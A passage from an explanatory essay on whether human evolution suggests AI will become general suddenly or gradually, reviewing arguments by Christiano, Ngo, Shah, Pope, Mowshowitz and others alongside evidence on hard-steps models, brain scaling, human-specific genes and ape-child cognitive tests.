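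These figures are a rough guide, because AI Impacts had not finished its search and doesn't give the total number of advances needed to calculate a rate. It also leaves out measures that start from zero. For example, the first scooter of a new brand is an infinite increase in the number of such scooters, but an unimportant one. Some people argue that AGI might likewise be a new kind of thing and could start at a high level. AI Impacts replies that an important new ability should also affect some older and broader measure, such as how well people can turn resources into profit. A very powerful first AGI would therefore cause a jump in those measures too, and such jumps are rare.

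AI Impacts answers the argument from hominins much as Christiano does. Evolution selected for short-term physical and social success, and it is unclear that humans are disproportionately better at achieving this than earlier hominins were. It is also unclear whether humans owe their achievements to better individual minds or to better ways of sharing ideas, such as language.

A related argument is that if a larger brain made most of the difference, more computing hardware might bring sudden gains in AI. AI Impacts replies that if hardware were a cheap way to improve AI, developers would already be using enormous amounts of it before they reached AGI. It answers the idea that intelligence rests on one simple algorithm by saying that people have invented many simple things, yet large jumps are still rare.

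The argument from payoff thresholds is harder to dismiss. Steady improvement can bring a sudden gain in usefulness, as when boats improve for centuries and then one more small improvement lets them reach the next island. AI Impacts answers with an imaginary gun market. Suppose guns became a hundred times more useful once their bullets travelled faster than 500 metres per second, and current guns managed only 100. Manufacturers would spend up to almost a hundred times the cost of an ordinary gun to reach that speed. The new gun would be far better but also far more expensive, so value for money would hardly jump. Nuclear weapons seem to fit this pattern, since they brought a huge jump in explosive power per kilogram but no obvious jump in cost-effectiveness.

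This reply works only if manufacturers know about the threshold and have some idea of how to cross it. Gunmakers can measure the speed of a bullet, but AI developers may not know what their systems lack, in which case they cannot spend money on it in advance. The gun example also allows a large jump in bullet speed. Breadth might be more like bullet speed than value for money, so the range of tasks one system can learn could jump while the economic return on AI rose smoothly.

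A possible case of this is AlphaZero, which some people had told AI Impacts was a discontinuity in the ability of a single system to play several games. AI Impacts had not checked this, but asked whether anyone had tried to improve that ability before. If nobody had, the jump would fit Christiano's rule that neglected features can change abruptly, and would show that breadth had been neglected in at least one area of AI.

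AI Impacts found none of the arguments for a discontinuity near AGI convincing, but considered the question open. Its survey is good evidence that the measures people care about rarely jump, but weaker evidence about breadth, because few developers had tried to measure or improve breadth when the survey appeared.

### Overlooked ideas and growing computing power

Evolution may have missed something simple for a long time, and AI developers will avoid sudden jumps only if they do not make similar oversights. In *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, Ngo doubts that they can avoid such oversights. He points out that the AI field dismissed neural networks after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons*, a 1969 book on the limits of simple networks. He also suspects that someone who had never seen cultural learning would not have predicted that it could greatly increase the fitness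 of chimpanzees. AI developers have humans as an example to copy, but they have made little progress in understanding how human intelligence works.

Christiano could answer that large jumps remain rare even though fields often overlook big ideas. Ngo thinks AI differs from most technologies because an automatic training process does most of the detailed design. People choose the general method and the data, and training adjusts the network's many internal numbers. Developers do not understand those details well, so he thinks they are more likely to miss an important general idea.

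AI also depends directly on computing power, which has been growing exponentially. Ngo asks whether computing power and new ideas are substitutes or complements. If they are substitutes, more computing power makes each idea matter less, and steady growth in hardware keeps progress smooth even when ideas arrive irregularly. If they are complements, more computing power makes each idea matter more, so an idea that developers find late has a larger effect.

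A toy calculation shows how strong the second effect needs to be. Suppose a system's ability equals the square root of its computing power, and a new idea makes it equal to the computing power itself. With 100 units of computing power, the idea raises ability from 10 to 100, a tenfold gain. With 10,000 units, it raises ability from 100 to 10,000, a hundredfold gain. So if computing power grows while developers overlook such an idea, the jump is bigger when they find it. But an idea that only doubles ability at any scale produces the same proportional jump no matter when they find it.

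Ngo was very uncertain whether ideas and computing power are substitutes or complements in AI. His best guess was that they used to be substitutes, when programmers built a lot of specialist knowledge into their systems, and had since become more like complements. He therefore thought the best comparisons for AI were fields that depend on something rapidly becoming cheaper, such as those that use DNA sequencing, rather than technology in general.

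Another objection is that developers may want a useful system but be unable to train for what makes it useful, because good feedback may be hard to give or the right training environments hard to build. Ngo thinks developers might create AGI by training on the demanding tasks that are easiest to measure and hoping that the skills carry over, as they did with GPT-3. Breadth would then be a side effect of training, as skill at science was a side effect of human evolution, and it could increase abruptly for the same reason.

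Christiano agrees that this can happen within a single training run, but argues that it can't happen across the field, because developers compare finished systems and choose the more useful ones. Ngo replies that many safety problems in 2020 had likewise appeared only in isolated cases, yet many researchers expected them to get worse as systems became more general. How far this objection applies depends on what AI training improves, which is more a matter of evidence than argument.

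### What Ngo's credences are about

Ngo gives rough probabilities for some of these claims. He puts the chance that simple changes to chimpanzees or other animals would make them much better at accumulating culture at 50%. By a simple change he means one that moderately strong selection for culture could produce in, say, 100,000 years. He puts the chance that people will continually pursue every simple but powerful change to their AI systems at 30%. Neither number is a probability that AI will become general suddenly.

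He also divides 100% among three explanations of why other species lack advanced cultural skills, according to which he thinks matters most:

| Main explanation | Ngo's credence | What it suggests about AI |
|---|---|---|
| Such skills are not very useful until a species has strong general and social skills | 40% | Usefulness could rise abruptly |
| Natural selection does not directly favour them in such species | 45% | Christiano's argument is on the right track |
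| They are too complex for such species to acquire | 15% | New skills could come quickly once their prerequisites exist |

The explanations that favour abrupt change total 55%, so Ngo is almost evenly divided. One reason for the 40% is work by Lewis and Laland suggesting that culture becomes much more useful as copying becomes more accurate. Ngo gives Christiano's explanation 45% partly because he can imagine breeders giving chimpanzees useful cultural skills within a few thousand years. His main doubt about it is that chimpanzees and other animals already help each other even when doing so puts them at a disadvantage. Altruism was able to evolve, perhaps by starting among relatives, so it is puzzling that simple forms of culture did not spread in the same way if they were even more useful.

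A commenter combined the probabilities given for the first two claims, 50% and 30%, into a 15% chance that both are true, assuming they are independent. If Christiano's argument needs both, Ngo should be 85% confident that it fails. Ngo, however, had reported only a small shift towards a very fast takeoff. He replied that he was several steps down a chain of arguments, and that with each step he became less sure that the debate was still about the right thing.

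The calculation also assumes that a simple change to chimpanzees would help Christiano's case. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher now at Google DeepMind, thought it could weaken that case, because developers are more likely to find a large improvement by accident if it takes a simple change than if it takes many complicated steps. Whether a simple change leads to a jump depends on when developers find it, so the 50% figure alone supports neither view.

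### The target and the optimiser

Shah's main reply to Ngo is that the argument never depended on people being cleverer than evolution. Even if developers searched for improvements as blindly as natural selection does, he would still expect smooth progress so long as they judged their systems by usefulness. Unlike developers, evolution did not select for culture or intelligence, so he thinks it is misleading to say that evolution overlooked them.

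He compares evolution to a physics student who takes up abstract algebra to understand relativity. Years of physics have prepared the student well, so their ability in algebra jumps, although their physics has improved steadily. This does not show that algebra must always be learned in a jump, because a student who had studied it from the beginning would have improved gradually.

Ngo answered that evolution can equally well be described as selecting for fitness badly, since culture eventually increased fitness greatly. Shah asked in reply whether a monkey with slightly more culture than its neighbours would have more children. If not, selection would not have favoured culture, however much it later helped whole populations.

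Shah explains persuasively why the human record looks abrupt, but his conclusion about AI also depends on small improvements leading all the way to humanlike breadth. Developers who select for usefulness will keep a small improvement when they find one, but that does not guarantee that there will always be another one to find. If AI systems lack something like Yudkowsky's missing gear, developers could select for the right thing and still see a jump in breadth when they find the gear.

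Ngo proposed a thought experiment to separate these possibilities, in which breeders select monkeys over many generations for progress towards a technological civilisation. If human progress was abrupt because evolution had not been selecting for it, the monkeys should improve much more smoothly than human ancestors did. If minds improve in jumps, the monkeys' progress should look much like the human record. Shah expected smoother progress, at least if the breeders could reward early signs of intelligence and culture, while Ngo leaned slightly the other way. Nobody can run this experiment, but it shows that Shah and Ngo disagree about which intermediate minds are possible and useful, and the history of chimpanzees alone cannot settle that.

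### Competition between species and between projects

Christiano also expects small steps because of competition. Individual AI projects often improve suddenly when someone fixes a mistake or adds a missing technique, but he expects this to be rare among the leading projects, which have already made the easy improvements. He attributes the rapid progress in Go to a large laboratory taking over from individual programmers. He expects that by the time anyone is close to AGI, there will be too much investment for any project to gain a similar lead by taking on a neglected problem.

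Human evolution might seem to count against this. Species also compete, yet one got far ahead of all the others, so perhaps competition will not prevent one AI project from doing the same.

The comparison with human evolution is weak in several places. Most species were not competing at science or cumulative culture, so they were under little pressure to keep up in these. A species also cannot copy a useful gene from a distant relative, while an AI company can read a rival's papers, hire its staff or imitate its products. Finally, the difference between humans and chimpanzees looks more abrupt than it was because the many hominins with intermediate brains died out.

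Competition still does not guarantee small steps. Yudkowsky points out that nobody launched a cryptocurrency a year before Bitcoin with 95% of its ideas and a tenth of its transactions. The Wright brothers built prototypes before their successful aeroplane, but none that flew 80% slower. In such cases, earlier versions contained much of the technology but had almost none of the effect. Christiano asked why such jumps should happen only with the final, world-changing system. If powerful prototypes can appear suddenly, some should also appear earlier in ordinary industries. Yudkowsky thought regulation and slow adoption might keep such prototypes from earning much money before then, which makes the disagreement harder to test with economic data.

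### Widening the collection instead of the system

AI as a whole could also become more general without any single system becoming much broader. Drexler (2019) observes in *Reframing Superintelligence* that studies of very advanced AI usually picture it as one rational agent, an idea that began as an idealised model of human decision makers. He instead describes a growing collection of AI services that each stay specialised but together come to cover the tasks people expect of a general intelligence.

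Human evolution is a poor guide to this route. A hominin needed all its abilities in one brain, whereas a company can send a translation task to one system and an engineering problem to another. Human societies divide up work too, but each worker can usually retrain for a different job. In Drexler's version, the collection of systems might have humanlike breadth even if no single system did.

In *AGI safety from first principles*, Ngo starts from a definition of intelligence by Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, as the ability to do well on a broad range of cognitive tasks. A large enough collection of specialised services could meet that definition, but Ngo disagrees with Drexler about how a system comes to do well on those tasks. He argues against relying only on specialised services with the example of running a company, a job with too little data to train one.

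A defender of Drexler's view could propose dividing the job into smaller tasks with more training data, such as forecasting sales, drafting contracts and comparing suppliers. Someone or something would still have to decide which tasks mattered, notice new kinds of problems, and combine the results into a plan. That part of the job has as little training data as the whole. If people do it, they supply the breadth that the services lack. If an AI does it, or builds new services whenever the company needs them, that AI has to generalise well beyond the tasks it was trained on.

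Ngo's reply is therefore a good reason to doubt that every service could stay narrow, but not to expect a sudden jump in generality. An AI might generalise from routine office work to managing a small project, then a department and eventually a company, and it would be partly general for most of that time.

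## The view that human evolution is weak evidence about AI

Yudkowsky and Christiano draw opposite conclusions about AI from human evolution. On the weak-evidence view, nobody should conclude much from it. Human abilities may have grown quickly because of a bottleneck that AI never had. Human evolution is also a single case, and nobody would be here to study it if it had failed. Engineers also do not search for better designs the way natural selection does. Some of these differences make it more likely that partly general AI will come first, while others make it less likely.

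### A bottleneck that AI never had

Soares uses "sharp left turn" to mean a point at which an AI's abilities suddenly spread to many fields while the methods that kept it safe stop working. People who expect one often cite human evolution, in which slow genetic change produced brains that learn much faster than genes can change. Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, accepts that human abilities rose sharply but argues that the cause does not apply to AI. The essay won first prize in a contest run by the funder Open Philanthropy.

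An animal's brain takes billions of small learning steps in its lifetime, but nearly everything it learned is lost when the animal dies. Only its genes carry over, and natural selection changes these very slightly from one generation to the next. Humans got around this loss by teaching their young, who could start from what their parents knew.

Pope estimates how much difference this made. If a brain updates itself twice a second and a generation lasts 20 years, one person's brain makes about 1.2 billion updates while natural selection makes one. Even if only one ten-thousandth of what each generation learns survives in its culture, culture advances about 100,000 times as fast as genetic evolution. If only one millionth survives, culture is still over a thousand times as fast. Pope assumes that an update to a brain is worth at least as much as a generation of natural selection, and thinks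 it is probably worth more, but offers no measurement.

On this account, individual brains improved smoothly, and humanity's abilities jumped because an enormous amount of learning was no longer being wasted. AI developers have no comparable waste to eliminate, because they put much of their computing power into one large training run and keep the result. Pope doubts that OpenAI used even as much computing power to tune GPT-4's design as it used for the final run.

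Researchers have tried training methods that put a fast learning process inside a slower one, as in evolution. One of these, Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning, used 10 to 40 times as much computing power in the inner process as in the outer one, which is still tiny compared with a factor of a billion. According to Pope, later work achieved about the same performance with almost all of that inner learning removed.

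Developers train each new model from scratch, which discards earlier work much as the death of a generation does, but reusing all of that work would help only a little. Each leading model uses far more computing power than the one before. If each uses ten times as much, all the earlier models together used only about 11% as much as the newest.

Pope concludes that humans became broadly capable because their culture held more and more to learn, not because of a small change to the brain. If so, human evolution gives no reason to expect an AI's abilities to broaden suddenly unless its training data also becomes much broader. Partly general systems are then more likely to come first, because developers can broaden the data one field at a time. How much of human breadth came from culture is a separate empirical question.

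Without this bottleneck, AI lacks one cause of the human jump, but its partly general stage could also be shorter. Humans waited a long time before their jump partly because there was little knowledge to learn from. A clever person in the Stone Age could not learn calculus because nobody had invented it. An AI that became good at learning from text would find mathematics, law and medicine already written down, and might quickly become more general.

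### Whether an explained jump is still evidence

In *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence For the Sharp Left Turn* (2023), Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, rejects the claim that evolution provides no evidence. He argues that if human civilisation had developed gradually over millions of years, people would surely have taken this as a sign that AI would develop gradually too. If a gradual history would have been evidence against a sudden change in AI, then the abrupt history that occurred must be evidence for one.

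Pope replied in a comment on the response that if learning systems had a general tendency to improve in jumps, the human jump would be almost certain, but that culture would have made it almost certain even without that tendency. Observing the jump therefore does not help to tell whether the tendency exists. In the formula from Christiano's argument, where the human record can multiply the odds of jumps by at most 1/*p*, Pope is saying that *p* is close to 1.

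Both can be partly right. Suppose the human jump was certain if the general tendency exists and 95% likely if it does not. A smooth history would have ruled the tendency out, but the actual, abrupt history multiplies the odds of the tendency by only 1/0.95, or about 1.05. Mowshowitz's test therefore shows that the human jump is some evidence for the tendency, but that evidence could be very weak. Its strength depends on how confident one is that culture explains the jump.

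Mowshowitz also argues that AI may have something like culture after all. Pope allows that AI progress could still speed up sharply if AIs took over AI research or gathered new training data for themselves. Mowshowitz compares the first to people working out how to teach other people, and the second to people creating lessons for their children. Pope expects a smaller jump than culture produced, because neither process would suddenly be many orders of magnitude faster than what came before. Mowshowitz questions this, because many copies of a human-level AI researcher could work in parallel at computer speed.

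This parallel is mainly about speed. AIs that do research might already be partly general when progress accelerates. If so, partly general systems would come first but might soon be outdated. Mowshowitz adds that if human breadth came from culture and repeated redesign, that is a reason to expect AI to become more general too. This is plausible, but it supports the view that AI will grow broader rather than the view that general AI will arrive suddenly.

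Byrnes has tried to repair the comparison. In 2023, as Mowshowitz reports, he pointed out that language models could not yet learn autonomously the way humans and AlphaZero can, but that future models probably would. His 2025 review of the sharp left turn debate bases the analogy on human learning and invention instead of genetic evolution. Humans developed calculus, for example, without a teacher who already understood it, by coming up with ideas, checking whether they made sense, and building on the ones that did.

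This version avoids Pope's main objection because it doesn't depend on how slowly genes change. It also suggests that an AI that could learn this way could move into new fields by itself, without people supplying broader data. Partly general systems that depended on human data might still come first. But if autonomous learning required a very different design, those systems would not be earlier versions of the same kind of AI, and experience with them would be less useful. Byrnes's version therefore makes a late jump more believable than Pope allows. It gives little indication of how large the jump would be, because human invention took thousands of years and many people.

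### A single case that had to succeed

Even a well-chosen analogy with human evolution would rest on one example. Hannun (2021), in *The Role of Evolution in Machine Intelligence*, notes that nature is the only system that has developed humanlike intelligence, which leaves "a sample size of one". One example could still be informative if it were picked at random, but this one wasn't, because only a species that became intelligent can ask how intelligence evolved.

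In *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, Shulman and Bostrom (2012) examine how the problem illustrated by Yudkowsky's burglars, which they call an observation selection effect, affects a related argument. The argument is that engineers should be able to create human-level AI because blind evolution created human intelligence.

Suppose 1,000 planets each have animals about as clever as apes. Something like humans will evolve on 900 of them if the next stage is easy, but on only one if it is hard. Someone who considers the two cases equally likely then learns that humans evolved on Earth. If Earth were a planet drawn at random from the 1,000, this would be 900 times as likely in the easy case, and the person should become 99.9% confident that the stage is easy. But in both cases, everyone who asks this question lives on a planet where the stage succeeded. They were certain to observe success,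 so they should remain at 50%.

Philosophers disagree about whether 50% is the right final answer. It follows from the self-sampling assumption, under which observers should reason as if they were a random sample of the observers who exist. Under a further principle, the self-indication assumption, people should favour possibilities in which more observers like them exist. The easy case has 900 times as many successful planets, so adding this principle brings the answer back to 99.9%. Shulman and Bostrom point out that many people find its consequences hard to accept. For example, anyone who gives even a tiny probability to a universe with infinitely many observers like them would have to become certain of it.

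The selection effect is a serious problem for the idea that AI developers could easily repeat the last stage of human evolution. If that stage took extraordinary luck, developers could be stuck for a long time with systems no more general than an ape. The possibility of such luck makes partly general systems more likely to come first, and to last longer. The selection effect hides how difficult each stage was, but fossils can still show that the stages occurred, since even a lucky lineage would leave fossils of its intermediate members.

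### What crows, octopuses and dolphins add

Some evidence is much less affected by this selection effect. Human observers could have existed on a planet where no animal used echolocation, the ability of bats to find their way by listening for echoes. Shulman and Bostrom imagine someone who thinks it equally likely that echolocation evolves on every planet like Earth or on only 1% of them. Finding it on Earth makes the first possibility 100 times as likely as the second. Intelligence in animals outside the human line can be informative for the same reason.

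The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny wormlike creature that lived at least 560 million years ago. Octopuses nevertheless evolved large nervous systems, good memories and tool use. The ancestors of crows split from those of humans about 300 million years ago. An untrained crow named Betty bent a straight wire into a hook and used it to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. Shulman and Bostrom also count elephants and dolphins among the animals with advanced cognitive abilities, though dolphins may have no body part well suited to toolmaking.

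These cases suggest that fairly flexible minds are not very hard to evolve once animals have simple nervous systems. They don't show whether such minds can easily become humanlike. A crow's brain may work in a way that is hard to extend, just as a chess program's methods are hard to apply to anything else. All these animals also inherited nerve cells from the same distant ancestors, so their flexibility could depend on the same lucky early development. Eyes are a precedent, because the many kinds that evolved separately all use related light-sensitive proteins and some of the same control genes.

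Slides by Shulman, published by MIRI, list the three remaining possibilities. Human-level intelligence may be fairly easy to evolve, or it may be a hard step up from the level of a chimpanzee, crow or octopus. The third is that the common ancestor happened to have a brain design that was unusually easy to extend.

The absence of a second humanlike species does not show that humanlike minds are hard to evolve, because the first such species may prevent others. Humans took over the role of dominant tool user and, according to Shulman and Bostrom, caused mass extinctions that included all the other hominins. An intelligent species could therefore expect to find itself alone even if humanlike minds evolve easily.

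Animals such as crows and octopuses are the most direct biological evidence about the order of stages. Minds much broader than a chess program but much narrower than a person's evolved several times, while humanlike breadth evolved only in the human line. At least under natural selection, partly general minds seem to evolve more easily than humanlike ones. If they are also easier for engineers to build, even roughly, partly general systems are more likely to come first. But crows and octopuses never became humanlike, so we can't use them to estimate how long the next stage takes.

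### The dispute over hard steps

The timing of human evolution may show how lucky it was. In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter noticed that much of the time in which Earth could support life had passed before humans appeared. He argued that if intelligence usually evolved quickly, people should expect to find themselves on a younger planet. He proposed that intelligence depends on a few "hard steps". Carter (2007), in *Five or six step scenario for evolution?*, defines a hard step as one that is "against the odds within the allowed time".

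Watson (2025), in *The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions*, gives a formula for when such steps should happen. On the rare planets where all *n* steps occur within a habitable lifetime *t*, step *m* happens at time *mt*/(*n* + 1) on average. If Earth is habitable for 5.5 billion years, humans should appear after an average of 2.75 billion years with one hard step, about 4.1 billion with three, and about 4.6 billion with five. Humans appeared after about 4.5 billion years. Individual planets can differ greatly from these averages, so this comparison is only a rough guide to the number of steps.

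Shulman and Bostrom also conclude from the model, with high confidence, that at most one hard step has happened since humans and chimpanzees separated. Suppose there were five hard steps and the last one produced humans. Each of the other four could have happened at any point in the previous roughly four billion years. The chance that at least one of them fell within the final six million years is about 4 × 6/4,000, or 0.6%.

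Yudkowsky used similar reasoning to argue that the period after *Australopithecus* was probably too short for any very improbable step. The limit of one step is a weaker claim, because a last hard step could have failed to happen for hundreds of millions of years, in many kinds of clever animal, before it happened in the human line. One such step would be enough to make Yudkowsky's missing gear very difficult to find.

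Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2025), in *A reassessment of the “hard-steps” model for the evolution of intelligent life*, challenge the whole model. They compare eight published lists of hard steps and find the origin of *Homo sapiens* on every one. They offer two alternatives to the usual explanation that a step which seems to have happened only once was improbable. The first species to make the step may have kept others from repeating it, or other species may also have made it but died out and left no recognisable trace.

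Mills and colleagues explain the late arrival of humans by the slow development of a suitable environment. People need at least 53 to 59% of the present level of oxygen to live somewhere permanently, and Mills and colleagues estimate that the atmosphere has reliably held that much for only about the last 400 million years, or 9% of Earth's history. The late arrival of humans therefore need not mean that their evolution was unlikely. Humanlike intelligence might even have evolved several times among hominins or other primates before *Homo sapiens* drove its rivals to extinction. Mills and colleagues claim to have found a testable alternative to the hard-steps model, but not to have disproved it.

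In a paper published later in 2025, Watson still defends the model but adds long delays between biological events and the environmental changes they caused. This reduces the number of hard steps to two or three. His main candidates include oxygen-producing photosynthesis and the origin of complex cells, both of which came more than a billion years before the first ape.

The dispute has limited relevance to AI because AI developers do not have to wait for oxygen or invent complex cells. Luck in these early steps would make human evolution rare without making AI any harder. A lucky step in the evolution of the brain would be relevant, but the timing evidence is only consistent with such a step and does not show that it happened. If Mills and colleagues are right about extinct hominins, more than one species may have reached human-like intelligence. But such closely related species would have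 shared most of their brain design, so they would provide much less evidence than independent cases.

### How engineers search differently

Natural selection keeps only what works in each generation, so it could not favour a design that would become useful only after ten more changes. Engineers can make all ten changes at once and test the result. This makes partly general systems less necessary for AI. The many hominins intermediate between apes and modern humans existed partly because evolution could not skip them, so they are poor evidence that developers will have to build partly general systems.

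Natural selection can also work against intelligence in ways that do not apply to AI development. Shulman and Bostrom note that greater intelligence can use more energy and slow an animal's growth to maturity, and that animals in deadly environments may not live long enough to benefit from learning. Klotz (2026), in *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?*, argues that general intelligence is wasteful where conditions are stable and predictable. Humanlike breadth may therefore be rare because it seldom helped animals survive and reproduce, rather than because it is hard to design.

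Developers also have costs, but they can fund a system for years before it does anything useful. This makes it more likely that partly general AI systems will exist before fully general ones, including types that natural selection would have eliminated.

Partly general AI can earn money and attract attention much earlier than a partly general animal could take over a continent, because AI can be copied quickly and used before it is finished. In Yudkowsky's example, a helpful mutation took about 875 generations to spread through a population, whereas a company can copy a trained system onto many computers almost at once. The company can release the system half-finished because, as Ngo noted, people can fill in for its missing abilities. Fast copying may also shorten the time each system remains the best available, because a better one can replace it everywhere.

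Evolution can also get stuck with a poor design. Shulman and Bostrom describe a case in which the first nervous systems to evolve are poorly suited to further growth, but occupy every niche that a better design might have used. Engineers are better at abandoning a poor design, but profitable, limited systems could still draw money away from a better approach, much as Byrnes expects language models to overshadow brain-like AI. In that case, partly general systems would still come first, but they would be of a different kind from the systems that eventually became as general as humans.

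In practice, engineers do not use all the freedom they have. Hannun observes that AI research has its own form of inheritance, because successful network designs and training methods persist from one paper or program to the next. A training run can be very expensive, so developers have good reason to start from something that already works. AI therefore progresses partly in small steps, as evolution does, which again makes intermediate systems more likely.

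These differences also make it hard to compare timescales. Shulman and Bostrom estimated that simulating a billion years of nervous-system evolution in one year would take between 10³¹ and 10⁴⁴ operations per second. The fastest computer at the time ran at about 10¹⁶. A more efficient search could reduce the requirement, but they could not say whether by 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude. This uncertainty about evolution's efficiency is another reason not to convert its timescales into years of AI research.

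### How much evidence is left

These reasons weaken the evidence from human evolution but do not remove it. Apelike animals did become human in a few million years, so a change that fast is possible, regardless of any selection effect. This counts against any claim that the last stage must always be extremely long, but it is a much poorer guide to how likely a short last stage is in AI.

The formula from Christiano's argument shows how weak the evidence from human evolution may be. Suppose someone is 60% confident that culture fully explains the human jump, in which case minds that improve smoothly would have produced the same record. If culture does not fully explain it, they think smooth improvement had only a 20% chance of producing that record. The overall probability of the record under smooth improvement is then 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.2, or 0.68. The record therefore multiplies the odds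 that minds improve in jumps by at most 1/0.68, or about 1.5. A person who started 10% confident in jumps would end up at most about 14% confident, or about 11% if they were 90% sure of the cultural explanation.

That small increase applies to how minds evolve, and less of it carries over to AI, because developers can keep, sell and improve intermediate systems that natural selection would have discarded. Pope's conclusion that evolution provides no evidence is still too strong, but it is close to right if culture accounts for nearly all of the difference between what apes and humans can do.

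## What changed between apes and humans

If culture explains nearly everything that people can do and apes cannot, individual minds need not have changed much since the split from chimpanzees. Brains, genes, psychological tests and stone tools provide evidence about how much minds did change. None of this evidence measures breadth directly, but taken together it limits how large and sudden the change could have been.

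### Brains and neurons

Hominin brains may have grown in two long bursts. In *Pattern and rate in the Plio-Pleistocene evolution of modern human brain size*, Gingerich (2022) finds growth from 2 to 1.5 million years ago and from about 700,000 to about 10,000 years ago, with little change between 3.2 and 2 million years ago or between the two bursts. Püschel and colleagues instead see a smoother increase within each species. But even the shorter of Gingerich's bursts lasted half a million years, or about 20,000 generations. The typical change per generation was also nearly the same as biologists measure in living populations, so the growth does not require an unusual process.

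Volume is only a rough guide to what a brain contains, so the neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel counts neurons. The average human brain has about 86 billion, of which about 16 billion are in the cerebral cortex. *The elephant brain in numbers* (Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues, 2014) gives about 8 billion cortical neurons for chimpanzees and 9 billion for gorillas and orangutans. It also shows that a brain's total neuron count can be misleading. An African elephant has about 257 billion neurons, three times as many as a person, but 97.5% of them are in the cerebellum, a region that helps to control movement, and only 5.6 billion are in the cortex.

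Among primates, brain mass rises roughly in proportion to the number of neurons. Humans fit this scaling rule, so Herculano-Houzel (2012), in *The remarkable, yet not extraordinary, human brain as a scaled-up primate brain*, describes our brains as enlarged versions of an ordinary primate design. Gorillas and orangutans have about a third of our brain mass and about a third as many neurons. Herculano-Houzel and Kaas (2011), in *Gorilla and Orangutan Brains Conform to the Primate Cellular Scaling Rules*, suggest that great apes evolved unusually large bodies, contrary to the common conclusion that the human brain is three times too large for a primate of our size.

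The proportions inside the human brain are ordinary too. *Brain scaling in mammalian evolution* (2014), from the same research group, reports that the ratio of neurons in the human cortex to neurons in the rest of the brain is as expected for a primate, and is not the highest among primates. The prefrontal region, often associated with planning, has about 8% of the cortex's neurons in both humans and other primates, according to Neuroscience News' *Total Number of Neurons, Not Enlarged Prefrontal Region* (2016).

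These findings are good evidence that humans did not acquire a large new brain part, but they reveal much less about the brain's algorithms. Two brains with equal numbers of neurons in the same places could connect them differently or learn by different rules. Fossils cannot settle this either, because a cast of the inside of a skull preserves only the rough outer shape of the brain. Yudkowsky could therefore be right that better algorithms made most of the difference, but neuron counts don't support him. They make it more plausible that a larger brain of the same design could do more.

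Differences between people suggest that the number of cortical neurons cannot be the whole explanation. *The uniqueness of the human brain* (2024) reviews three studies of the human cortex, which found averages from about 10 to 21 billion neurons. In each study, some people had about twice as many as others. The lowest count was 7.2 billion, slightly below the usual figure for a chimpanzee. Differences in method probably account for part of this spread, and they also make it risky to compare counts from separate studies. But if people with half as many cortical neurons as others can still learn the usual human range of tasks, the number of neurons does not by itself determine how wide a range of tasks a brain can learn.

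### Genes that shape the cortex

Human accelerated regions are stretches of DNA that stayed almost the same in other animals for millions of years but changed quickly in the human line. *An ancient enhancer rapidly evolving in the human lineage promotes neural development* (2025) reports about 3,000 of them, with an average length of about 260 DNA letters. Together they make up roughly 780,000 letters, or about 0.025% of the human genome. About 96% of the regions do not code for proteins, and many are enhancers, which help control when and where genes are active.

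This supports the claim that the genetic change was small relative to the whole genome. It gives less support to the idea of a single decisive change, because the accelerated regions are scattered over thousands of places. Researchers know little about what most of these regions do, and not all of them affect the brain. One seems to affect limbs. When researchers put the human version of another into mice, the mice developed a larger cortex with more densely packed neurons.

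Several recent experiments show how a few genes could enlarge the cortex. In *A dyad of human-specific NBPF14 and NOTCH2NLB orchestrates cortical progenitor abundance*, Eşiyok, Liutikaite and colleagues (2025) tested two genes found only in humans. They used the brains of mouse embryos and chimpanzee organoids, which are small pieces of brain-like tissue grown from stem cells. NOTCH2NLB made the cells that give rise to neurons multiply. NBPF14 made more of those cells' offspring turn into a second type of cell, which is important for building a large cortex. The two genes did more together than either did alone, making the second type more common without using up the first.

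A longer growing period may also have contributed. *A Connectomic Hypothesis for the Hominization of the Brain* reports that one phase of cell division in these precursor cells lasted 17.5 hours in human organoids and 12.8 hours in chimpanzee organoids. Small changes in gene regulation could produce such a delay without changing the basic primate plan.

Other genetic changes affect the shape of cells as well as their number. *Human-specific morphoregulatory signatures in basal radial glia characterise neocortex evolution* (2026) compares organoids from humans, chimpanzees and gorillas, and finds genes that give the human version of Eşiyok's second cell type a more complex shape. The review *So Fragile, So Human* (2026) describes a variant of one accelerated region that makes human neurons grow longer branches. Such changes could alter how neurons connect, and so how the brain processes information.

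Nobody has yet shown that any of these changes lets an animal learn a wider range of tasks. The closest finding is that the enhancer studied in the 2025 paper promotes cognitive flexibility, the ability to change behaviour when the rules of a task change. This is at most one part of being able to learn a wider range of tasks. The genetic evidence is about equally consistent with one powerful change to a mind and with hundreds of small ones.

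### Children and apes on the same tests

Giving apes and people the same tasks is a more direct way to compare their minds. In *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007) tested 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 German children aged two and a half. They chose that age because the children could already talk but had not learned to read or started school. Each participant spent three to five hours on 16 tasks that were new to them. Ten were about the physical world, such as tracking hidden rewards or comparing quantities, and six were about other individuals, such as following someone's gaze.

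The table gives the percentage of correct answers for each domain and for some of the tasks.

| Task | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| **All physical tasks** | 68 | 68 | 59 |
| Using a stick to reach a reward | 23 | 74 | 38 |
| Tracking a reward that changes place | 57 | 70 | 47 |
| Adding quantities | 64 | 69 | 61 |
| Finding a reward by the noise it makes | 85 | 61 | 56 |
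| Telling useful tools from useless ones | 71 | 61 | 63 |
| **All social tasks** | 74 | 36 | 33 |
| Copying a demonstrated solution | 86 | 10 | 7 |
| Understanding a hint about where a reward is | 84 | 63 | 65 |
| Pointing to a hidden reward | 72 | 74 | 73 |

The children had a clear lead only in the social domain. Herrmann and colleagues argue that if humans just had more general intelligence, the children should have led by a similar margin in both domains. They conclude that humans evolved special skills for learning from and communicating with others, and that children use these skills to acquire most other human abilities. On this account, the initial change was narrow but had very broad effects.

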